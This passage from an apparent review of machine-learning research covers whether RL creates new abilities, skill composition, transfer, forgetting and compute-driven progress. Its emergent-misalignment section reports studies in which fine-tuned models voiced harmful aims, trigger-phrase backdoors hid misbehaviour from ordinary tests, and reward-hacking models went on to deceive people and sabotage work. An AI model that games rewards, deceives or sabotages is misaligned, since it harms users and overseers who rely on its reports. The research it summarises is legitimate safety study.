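Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) suspected that most experiments had stopped training too early. In *ProRL*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it made. Pass@k at large $k$ improved most on tasks where the starting model was weakest. On mathematics problems that the starting model already handled fairly well, it sometimes stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

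A later version of the ProRL model was one of the 20 that Yang tested, and it produced two of the five physics solutions that held up. Still, at its own token limit it reliably solved no more than three problems that its base model always got wrong. Yang's tests covered physics and mathematics, so they don't contradict the result on puzzles.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled more tightly what the model knew beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time. They then trained it with RL on problems that required applying one operation to the result of another, and rewarded only the final answer. The model learned to combine operations and could do so in longer chains. Fine-tuning on the same kind of problems did not have this effect. Yuan and colleagues concluded that RL can teach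 a new skill if the model already has its parts.

Other researchers questioned the reversal at large $k$ itself, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a $1-0.999^{1024}$, or 64%, chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues inspected some of the base models' solutions and found valid reasoning even on hard problems, so guessing can't explain all of the correct answers. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. Under this rule, a 32-billion-parameter RL model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME even at 1,024 attempts. Another language model judged the reasoning,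 and it can also make mistakes.

### Experiments with known training data

Nobody knows exactly which skills a commercial model learned in pretraining, so the conflicting results are hard to interpret. Several groups have therefore built small models whose training they control completely.

In the preprint *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with RL on problems of different lengths. An attempt counted as correct only if every step matched, so guessing didn't help.

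On problems of the familiar length, RL improved the score at one attempt but not at 128, as in Yue's experiments. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised the score at 128 attempts on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were far too hard.

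Zhang and colleagues use this to reconcile the earlier studies. Standard mathematics and programming tests resemble much of the pretraining data, so RL can add little at large $k$. RL can add more on unfamiliar puzzles, as long as the model sometimes solves them. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model usually fails in one attempt but solves within many.

In *Select and Improve*, a preprint from June 2026, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman asked what RL does with the methods a model already knows. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 10 and unfamiliar symbols stand for the digits. In half of the problems, the model had to carry out a list of steps. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 3. In the other half, it was given the result and had to find the starting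 number.

Working forwards suits the first type and working backwards suits the second. The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture, using problems with two to five steps. They then applied RL with six to nine steps. Accuracy on these longer problems changed as follows:

| Methods taught before RL | Before RL | After RL |
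|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

At first, the model that knew both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps, RL taught it to match the method to the problem, and then gradually made it better at each method. The models that knew only one method never discovered the other through RL, and they stayed poor at the type of problem their method didn't suit.

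Some methods that RL seems to create may already have been present in the model. In an experiment where 90% of the problems suited forward reasoning, the model came to reason forwards about 90% of the time. An observer who saw only the second half of training might think RL had created the method. R1-Zero's increasing tendency to check its work could have a similar cause.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried to reproduce the kind of result that Yuan and colleagues had reported, using RL to train a model on chains of three to five linked problems. RL worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but without those examples the model made no progress, even though it could solve each problem separately. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' results, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

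### Why the same training succeeds or fails

Two preprints from November 2026 suggest that the difference depends on whether the model ever happens to succeed.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 58671 into 86715 and then 16715. After learning the operations separately, all three models performed each one almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem.

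Qu then gave each model the same RL training, either straight away or after fine-tuning on 100 worked combinations. The scores are for single attempts:

| Model | RL straight away: before → after | RL after 100 examples: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% |

Gemma did have a few successes to learn from, though it had seemed to have none. Qu found that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems, which were different from the test problems, at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. Yuan's model may have had some too, while the model Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on separate problems may not have. Qu didn't test either model, so neither is certain.

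Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, worked out how many successes are needed in one simple setting. They trained models with 1.3 to 85 million parameters on text games where, for example, a key usually opens a chest. A working key still fails one time in five. In 5% of chests the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player must use another tool, such as a hammer. After two failures, the chance that the lock has changed is

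$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.2^2}=57\%,$$

and with one try left it is better to switch to the hammer.

The researchers varied how often the pretraining games showed this switch. When it appeared in 1 of 23 decisions that followed two failures, 9 of 10 RL runs that used small groups of attempts learned to switch. None of 90 runs learned to when it appeared in at most 1 of 232. In those runs, RL made the switch even rarer because it kept rewarding the key.

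GRPO learns only from groups in which some attempts succeed and others fail, so Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues counted the groups likely to contain a winning switch. If an attempt at problem $i$ makes such a switch with probability $q_i$ before training, and each group has $N$ attempts, the expected number is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right].$$

Each term is pass@$N$ for the winning switch. A run had about a 10% chance of learning the skill with 10 such groups, an even chance with about 35, and about a 90% chance with 80.

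The count explains why many small groups can work better than a few large ones. Suppose a run has 102,400 attempts and $q$ is 0.02 for chests with changed locks. Dividing the attempts into groups of 4 gives 1,280 groups with a changed lock, about 99 of which contain a winning switch. Dividing them into groups of 256 gives only 20 groups with a changed lock, nearly all of which contain a winning switch. In the experiments, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

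With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs also learned the skill that had seemed impossible, a switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. That was almost exactly the number of runs predicted from the count. The smaller runs alone might have suggested that RL can only strengthen existing habits.

In most runs, the model learned to switch tools either for all nine test obstacles or for none. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during RL, yet its probability of trying that tool after repeated failures rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit from its successes on the other obstacles. So RL can only reinforce a skill that sometimes succeeds during training, but the model doesn't have to try every action that uses the skill.

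The threshold of 35 depends on the game and the training settings. For example, a lower learning rate raised it by a factor of two to three. The researchers couldn't yet test the count on a normal language model, because the 7-billion-parameter model they tried didn't play whole games reliably.

### Can pass@k show that an ability is new?

Repeated failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails eight times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 128 failures, it could still be as high as about 2.3%. Yang therefore gave the base models more attempts at the problems that only RL models had solved. In one check, the base models solved 87 of 121 such problems with 56 more tries.

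Making more attempts doesn't fully settle whether an ability is new. At ordinary sampling settings, a language model gives every possible token some probability, so it has some chance of writing any solution that fits within its length limit. As $k$ grows, pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, therefore approaches 100% for every solvable problem. Before training, AlphaGo Zero's random network could also, in principle, have played a brilliant game by luck, but few people would say that training merely elicited its skill at Go. If an ability counts as new only when the earlier chance of success was exactly zero, RL almost never creates new abilities.

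The result also depends on whether researchers look at single steps or whole solutions. In the February 2026 preprint *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues argue that small improvements in each step can produce a new ability overall. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the problem with probability $0.3^5=0.0024$. Raising the accuracy of each step to 70% increases that probability to $0.7^5=0.168$.

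Wang and colleagues treat the first figure as so low that the model would look incapable even after 128 attempts. But the pass@k formula gives a 27% chance of at least one success, so a test would quite often reveal the ability. Their argument is stronger for longer problems. With ten steps, the same improvement raises pass@128 from 0.08% to 97%. The model can then solve problems it would almost never have solved before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

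Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the definition. A capability always depends on stated conditions, so going from 2% to 60% is already a new capability when the model gets one attempt. The dispute over pass@k is about the narrower question of whether the model could already find the solution within a certain number of tries. Researchers can answer that only if they state the number of tries and the token limit, and use a check that rules out lucky guesses.

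The number of tries a model needs also matters in practice. A user with a reliable verifier can run the base model 128 times and pick out the solution that works. Without a verifier, the user can't tell which of the 128 answers is correct, so the more reliable model can do something for them that the base model can't.

### Do the results apply to the largest models?

The experiments that controlled pretraining used models with at most 100 million parameters. Those that added known skills to existing models used models with up to 8 billion, and the largest model in Yang's comparison had 32 billion. R1-Zero has 671 billion, far more than any of these. Yue and colleagues wanted to test it but found that running it enough times was impractical.

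A smaller test used Magistral Medium, a Mistral model trained with RL that performed about as well as R1. With one attempt per question, it did much better than the model it was trained from, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that the finding isn't limited to small models, although the test used AIME, which has only 30 questions a year and resembles material common in large models' pretraining data.

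A larger base model could make RL either less or more likely to add new abilities. It already has more skills for RL to bring out, but it also has more component skills and probably produces more rare successes, which gives RL more to build on. Yang found that four of the five RL models with at least 7 billion parameters newly solved more physics problems than any of the smaller ones. But the additional gain was about one point, and some of it came from the grading program rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form.

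The amount of RL may matter more than the size of the model. If a skill becomes learnable after enough successful groups, as in the game with the keys, a company that can run many more attempts will train skills that a university experiment can't. The small studies are therefore more useful for showing when RL can teach a new skill than the limits of what RL can teach.

Results from the strongest current models don't settle the question either. GPT-6 Astra resolved Erdős conjectures that had no known solution to copy, and Lean checked the proofs, so lucky guessing doesn't explain the results. But outside researchers can't run the model as it was before RL, so they can't tell whether it would have found the same proofs from what it learned in pretraining, given enough attempts.

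## Which skills carry over to new tasks, and which are lost?

Whether training creates a skill or only brings it out, developers want it to work beyond the training problems. Researchers call this transfer, but the word covers several things. Suppose a model has learned to add ten-digit numbers:

- In near transfer, it can add twelve-digit numbers or cope with a differently worded question.
- In far transfer, addition helps it with a less similar task, such as finding a mistake in a company's accounts.
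- In combination, it uses addition together with another skill it has, such as multiplying prices by quantities and adding up the bill.
- Retention means that it can still add after developers have trained it to do something else.

A model can do well at one of these and badly at another. Where a skill comes from, and where it sits, suggests what to expect from each route:

| Route | Using the skill on new tasks | Keeping older skills |
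|---|---|---|
| Hand-coding | Works as far as the written procedure applies | Safe unless new code interferes with old code |
| Training on data | Depends on which pattern the network found | At risk, because many skills share the same weights |
| Instruction | Works wherever the model can follow the text | Safe, but the new skill goes when the text does |
| Imitation | Works best in situations like the demonstrator's | At risk, especially if the demonstrator works very differently from the model |
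| Invention | Works best in situations like those the trials reached | At risk, but perhaps less so, because the model trains on its own attempts |

Experiments on language models support most of these expectations, with some important exceptions.

### The same facts in context and in weights

A model that trains on the sentence "B's mother is A" often can't say who A's son is, a failure known as the reversal curse. If the same sentence is in its prompt, it usually answers correctly. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of learning by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same texts either in its context or through fine-tuning. The facts in the texts were invented, so the model couldn't have learned them in pretraining.

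One set of texts introduced fictional celebrities by name and then described them, for example as the director of a certain film. The model had to match a description to the right name from four options. It was almost always right when the texts were in its context, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, which is much worse than guessing. Whatever the question was, the fine-tuned model chose the names of some other celebrities, whose names had come after their descriptions in training.

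The training objective helps explain this. Fine-tuning on "Daphne Barrington is the director of this film" raises the probability of the description given the name. Answering the question depends on the probability of the name given the description, which this training doesn't directly raise. When the sentence is in the model's context, attention can connect the name and the description in either direction.

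The advantage of context was smaller in other tests:

- **Comparisons.** From "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. Context helped less here, perhaps because the nonsense words made a long prompt harder to use. Its results on the celebrity test also fell when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense.
- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it follows that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning gave better results than chance, and context gave much better ones.
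- **A connected set of facts.** These texts described 110 categories of animals and objects under invented names. Fine-tuning allowed some reversals, probably because related facts pointed to the same answer. Neither method worked well for a category about which the texts gave only a single fact.
- **A new procedure.** The model had to rewrite mathematical expressions by invented rules, in combinations it hadn't seen. Context was better with few examples, but only fine-tuning kept improving as the number of examples grew.

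A smaller version of Gemini sometimes did worse with context than with fine-tuning, so the advantage of context also depends on how well a model can use it. All the results come from one family of models released in 2024.

Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap by having the model read the texts in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as context on the celebrity test and better on many of the other tests. The additions contained no outside information, but after training on them the model could answer questions it had previously got wrong.

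### Copied solutions compared with rewarded attempts

Both imitation and RL change a model's weights, but many researchers believe that RL transfers better. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, here means training on correct solutions. The team trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules or the images.

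In the card task, the model must use four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this change. With a king, a 6 and two 4s, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24 works under the training rule. Under the new rule the sum is 27, so the model needs another solution, such as 4 × (13 − 6) − 4. In the navigation task, the model learned to follow a route with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Other tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the routes from New York to other cities.

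| Test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards in images, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards in images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

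The figures for new directions count individual steps, so they look higher than success rates for whole routes would.

RL improved every result and SFT worsened every one, but these results don't fully support the paper's title. Before the extra training, the model chose the correct step 80.8% of the time when it had to use "left" and "right", so the fall to 1.3% after SFT mainly shows that it lost a skill it already had. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) makes this criticism of many such comparisons. It also notes that Chu's experiment didn't use long chains of reasoning as training examples, though such examples made imitation work so well for R1's students.

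The training prompts may explain much of the failure. If every prompt gives the same rule, a model can ignore the rule and still reduce its loss. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that varying the instructions during SFT largely solved this problem. Adding worked reasoning helped with harder problems, such as puzzles with five cards instead of four. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on the study's tests.

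RL's gains depended on how many times the model could revise an answer after feedback from a verifier. Under the new card rule, RL gained 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.48 with one. RL also needed some SFT first, because the original model's answers were too disorganised to earn useful rewards. If the SFT went on too long, RL could no longer restore performance under the new rules.

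Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, trace part of the difference to the loss. The slope of $-\ln P$ with respect to a weight $w$ is

$$-\frac{1}{P}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial w}.$$

The factor $1/P$ is 2 for a token the model gives a probability of 0.5, and 100 for one it gives 0.01. Training therefore pulls hardest towards the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities, including odd wording that may have nothing to do with the skill. Wu and colleagues multiply each token's loss by $P$ to cancel this factor. This one-line change improved results on several mathematics and programming tests. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) instead proposes filtering the training examples.

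More varied examples and a better loss may not remove the whole gap. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program to write step-by-step solutions for SFT. The SFT model did well on problems of the size it was trained on, but much worse on larger ones, where RL did better. The solutions all followed fixed templates, and more varied ones might have worked, so the result is stronger evidence against uniform demonstrations than against imitation in general.

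### Combining skills

If models could freely combine the skills they learn, developers could teach each skill separately and get the combinations without further training. *OMEGA* tests how close models come to this. In it, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with RL on about 1,000 problems at a time, then tested them on three kinds of new problem.

The first kind of new task was a harder version of the training task. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose by 61 points at the training difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the training difficulty and by 8 points on harder problems. The gains also stopped as difficulty increased. On a problem about common factors, accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3% even after training on levels one to four.

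Accuracy improved much less on problems that combined two separately trained skills. RL raised accuracy on one skill, counting shapes in rotated polygons, by almost 70 points, but most combined problems gained only a few points, and the best gained 15. Replacing one skill in a successful pair with a neighbouring skill removed most of the gain.

Accuracy improved least on problems that needed a new strategy. For example, the model might practise counting words by working through cases, such as words with one, two or three *c*'s. The test then asks for the number of words of length $n$ that use three letters, each available $n-1$ times. The easier method is to count all $3^n$ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter $n$ times, which gives 243 − 3 = 240 for $n=5$. Accuracy on most problems of this kind stayed near zero. On one, finding the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell by 30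 points from about 70%, so practising the familiar method had made the model worse at choosing another.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, got a more positive result from puzzles like the card game. They removed every training puzzle based on the pattern $A/B + C$. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use the pattern, first in puzzles with three numbers and then in longer ones. The base model could write such expressions but hardly ever used them for the right puzzle, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. This is better evidence that a model can combine skills in new ways than a longer chain of the same step would be.

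How the parts fit together also mattered. The model learned balanced expressions most easily and had most trouble when the complicated part came last. To make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3, for instance, one can use

$$\frac{8}{3-\frac{8}{3}}=24.$$

A model that writes from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 before it has worked out the divisor. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 61% of the time when it used patterns with this shape, and 88% of the time when the division had two numbers on each side.

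Park's puzzles all use the same four operations, while *OMEGA* often joins skills from different areas of mathematics. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. Yuan's model, which learned to apply one letter operation to the result of another, also trained on some combinations.

He and colleagues compared training on single operations with training on tasks that combine several. The operations act on data structures, which are ways of organising information in a program. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from 0, to give [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each kind of task, for the same number of training steps.

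Practice on single operations improved the model's performance on those operations but helped little with combined tasks, while practice on combined tasks improved both. The difference grew when the model had to switch between inserting and deleting. It was largest when the model had to work out several branches and merge their results. On longer problems of this kind, practice on single operations left accuracy near zero. The researchers found the same pattern with Llama and OLMo models on tasks that mixed insertion and deletion, and in a small test that required calls to software tools.

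Two inequalities help explain why. If the model makes errors on single operations at a rate of $\varepsilon$, its chance of failing a combined task is at most

$$C\,\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ measures how poorly the practice covers the situations that arise in the combined task. Even with ideal coverage, $C$ equals the number of steps. An error rate of 1% therefore allows a failure rate of up to 20% on a task with 20 steps, and more if the task leads to situations that the practice rarely included. In the other direction, suppose a mistake in the first step always ruins the answer. A model that fails only 5% of combined tasks can then make a mistake in at most 5% of first steps. Good results on wholes put a limit on errors in the parts, but good results on parts guarantee much less about the whole.

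Combined practice can help with ordinary mathematics too. In *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a language model joined existing problems in pairs. It called the first answer X and replaced a number in the second problem with, for example, "6 less than X". The researchers then compared RL on 12,000 of these pairs with RL on 12,000 ordinary problems. These are the average scores on ordinary tests:

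| Size of Qwen3 model | Mathematics: ordinary → paired practice | Other subjects: ordinary → paired practice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16.6 → 18.8 | 51.2 → 53.2 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 → 21.6 | 55.4 → 57.5 |
| 14 billion | 25.7 → 30.4 | 61.1 → 62.0 |
| 30 billion | 15.5 → 30.1 | 56.7 → 61.9 |

Paired problems are also harder, which could explain part of the gain. During ordinary training, the smallest model came to solve about 75% of the problems on every attempt, and such problems provide no training signal for GRPO. The large gain in the last row should also be interpreted cautiously, because ordinary RL left the 30-billion-parameter model with a lower mathematics score than the smallest model.

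Models can have similar trouble combining skills from separate examples in their context. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues gave 12 open models examples of simple operations on words. A star meant "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash meant "swap the two words". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the separate operations usually made results worse. For one 13-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples per operation rose from 2 to 30.

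The models often matched the question to one of the simple examples and carried out only that operation. Adding worked steps to the combined examples didn't reliably help. Results improved when the researchers rewrote each simple example as a combined one with a missing step, which showed where the operation belonged. A skill file that covers a whole procedure may therefore work better than several files that each describe a part. However, these experiments used very short tasks and mostly older models.

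### Catastrophic forgetting

New training can also destroy skills a network already has. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this with addition in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They trained a small network on sums that included a 1, such as 1 + 7, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it only on sums that included a 2. The network learned these easily, but it almost immediately began getting the earlier sums wrong.

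The two sets of sums share the same weights, and the gradient for 2 + 7 takes no account of 1 + 7. If developers mix old examples into the new training, the gradient includes both. They can also make important weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) did this in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* by adding a penalty to the new loss:

$$L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

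$F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on weight $w_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Neither method is easy to apply fully to a large language model, which has too many skills for developers to list and test.

RL seems to cause less forgetting than SFT. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested a model that controls a robot. When RL and SFT reached similar performance on a new task, the models trained with RL kept more of their earlier skills. Forgetting depended mainly on how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from its original answers, as measured by KL divergence.

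RL tends to keep that distance small because it strengthens answers the model already gives. Suppose a network sees a handwritten 7 and has to name any odd digit. It currently answers 7 with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.1, and an even digit otherwise. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in proportion, the probabilities become 0.83 and 0.17. For each correct answer, the new probability is the old one divided by $P(\text{success})$, the original chance of being right. The distance from the original network is therefore

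$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})=-\ln P(\text{success})=-\ln 0.6=0.51.$$

No other set of correct answers is closer. If a demonstrator always answers 1, which is equally correct, a network that copies the demonstrator ends up at a distance of $-\ln 0.1=2.30$, so it has changed far more than the task required.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation on a similar task. They calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behaviour and used those for SFT. The network then forgot even less than it did with RL, so imitation wasn't the cause of the forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, mainly because it trains on the model's own outputs. On-policy distillation should share this advantage, since the student also trains on text it writes itself.

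RL can still reduce performance, as *OMEGA* found when scores on its matrix problems fell by 30 points. Skills provided in context avoid this problem because reading a skill file doesn't change the model's weights. This makes them attractive for systems that keep learning after deployment.

### Emergent misalignment

Training sometimes transfers too widely. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The training data contained nothing about ethics or AI. Yet the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, or dangerous advice for someone who was bored.

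On eight questions selected by the researchers, another language model classified about 20% of its answers as misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or values. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The modified model's rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions fixed in advance. An open Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters reached roughly 5% on the selected questions. The version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. These rates depend heavily on the questions and the answer format, so they don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

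The researchers ran several controls:

- Models trained on secure code for the same requests did not become misaligned.
- Models trained on the same insecure code also stayed aligned if the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests were more willing to help with them, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the unrelated questions.
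- Models trained to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present gave misaligned answers almost only when they saw that phrase.

The second control is the most informative because it uses the same code. The assistant's apparent intention to deceive the user, rather than its skill at writing flawed code, seems to have spread to other subjects. The trigger result is worrying because an ordinary test without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

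The leading explanation as of 2026 is that this kind of training strengthens a character the model learned to imitate in pretraining. A model trained on many stories, arguments and confessions can predict how a malicious person would write. Fine-tuning on deceptive code makes the model more likely to write like that person, including when it gives advice on other subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. A feature that responds strongly to text by morally dubious characters became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model behave better. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored normal behaviour.

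This doesn't fully explain why the model fails to learn the narrower rule of writing bad code and behaving normally otherwise. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, using harmful medical advice instead of code. To train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in general, which fitted the data with smaller changes to the weights. A preference for small weights likewise favoured the general method in the network that learned modular addition.

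RL can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in programming environments where it could cheat. When it learned to earn rewards without solving the tasks, it also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage other work. If the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Training on insecure code also led to much less misbehaviour elsewhere when the context made the code legitimate.

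## How fast can capabilities grow by each route?

The speed of each route depends on what developers run out of first:

| Route | Scarce input | What more of it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coding | Programmers' hours | More rules, tools and harness code, which people then have to maintain |
| Training on data | Computing power and good data | Broad improvement, at a rapidly rising cost |
| Instruction | Accurate written guidance | An immediate gain on the tasks it covers |
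| Imitation | Demonstrators' time, or access to a stronger model | Quick progress towards the demonstrator's level |
| Invention | Repeatable tasks with a verifier, and computing power | Progress that can go beyond any demonstrator, mostly on similar tasks |

### Programmers' hours and written guidance

Hand-coded skills grow about as fast as people can write and check the code. MYCIN's team added roughly 100 rules a year between 1975 and 1978. Work on a harness can improve performance much faster, because the model already has most of the skill. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with more.

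These gains may shrink as models improve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that a specialised harness tends to lose its advantage over a basic one when the model is stronger. It hypothesises that this happens because developers now train models to do what the harness used to do, such as recovering from a failed step or deciding when a result is good enough.

Written guidance, such as a skill file, takes little computing power to use, but good guidance is hard to find. Claude lost most of the benefit of skill files when it had to search a public library for them. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve machine learning methods for scientific problems. With skill files, it often got better results by training larger networks for longer, but a good file can also save computation. On the CarbonGlobe benchmark, Claude switched to a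 network that produces its whole answer in one pass, which was about 500 times faster than the original and more accurate.

### Computing power and better algorithms

Developers can improve pretraining by using more computation or by using it more efficiently. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. They also collect estimates of efficiency, which researchers usually measure, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, by how much less computation a model needs to reach the same level of capability:

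| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5 times |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5 times |
| Pretraining in general | 3 times |
| All stages of training | 3.5 or 10 times, depending on the study |

The first two rows come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They found that some improvements save a larger share of the computation in larger training runs, so a company with little computing power benefits less from them.

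The rate is much higher for catching up to a level of capability that other models have already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that has reached each level with the least training computation so far. It estimates that the computation needed halves every two months. Later developers know that the level is reachable and can often train on outputs from models that have reached it, so this figure is weak evidence of how fast the best models improve.

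Researchers can use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, to measure how capabilities grow with computation. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points each time training computation grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. By this estimate, ten times as much computation adds $6.5\times\ln 10$, or about 15 points.

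A better model doesn't always need a larger training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less computation to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

### What are gains after pretraining worth?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains. Suppose that a model trained with computation $C$ improves after someone gives it a tool, and that a model without the tool would need computation $C'$ to do equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is

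$$\frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means that the tool helped as much as five times the training computation would have. Davidson and colleagues calculated this from results in other papers. Many of their figures are lower bounds, because they could often show only that the improved model had beaten some larger one:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
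|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
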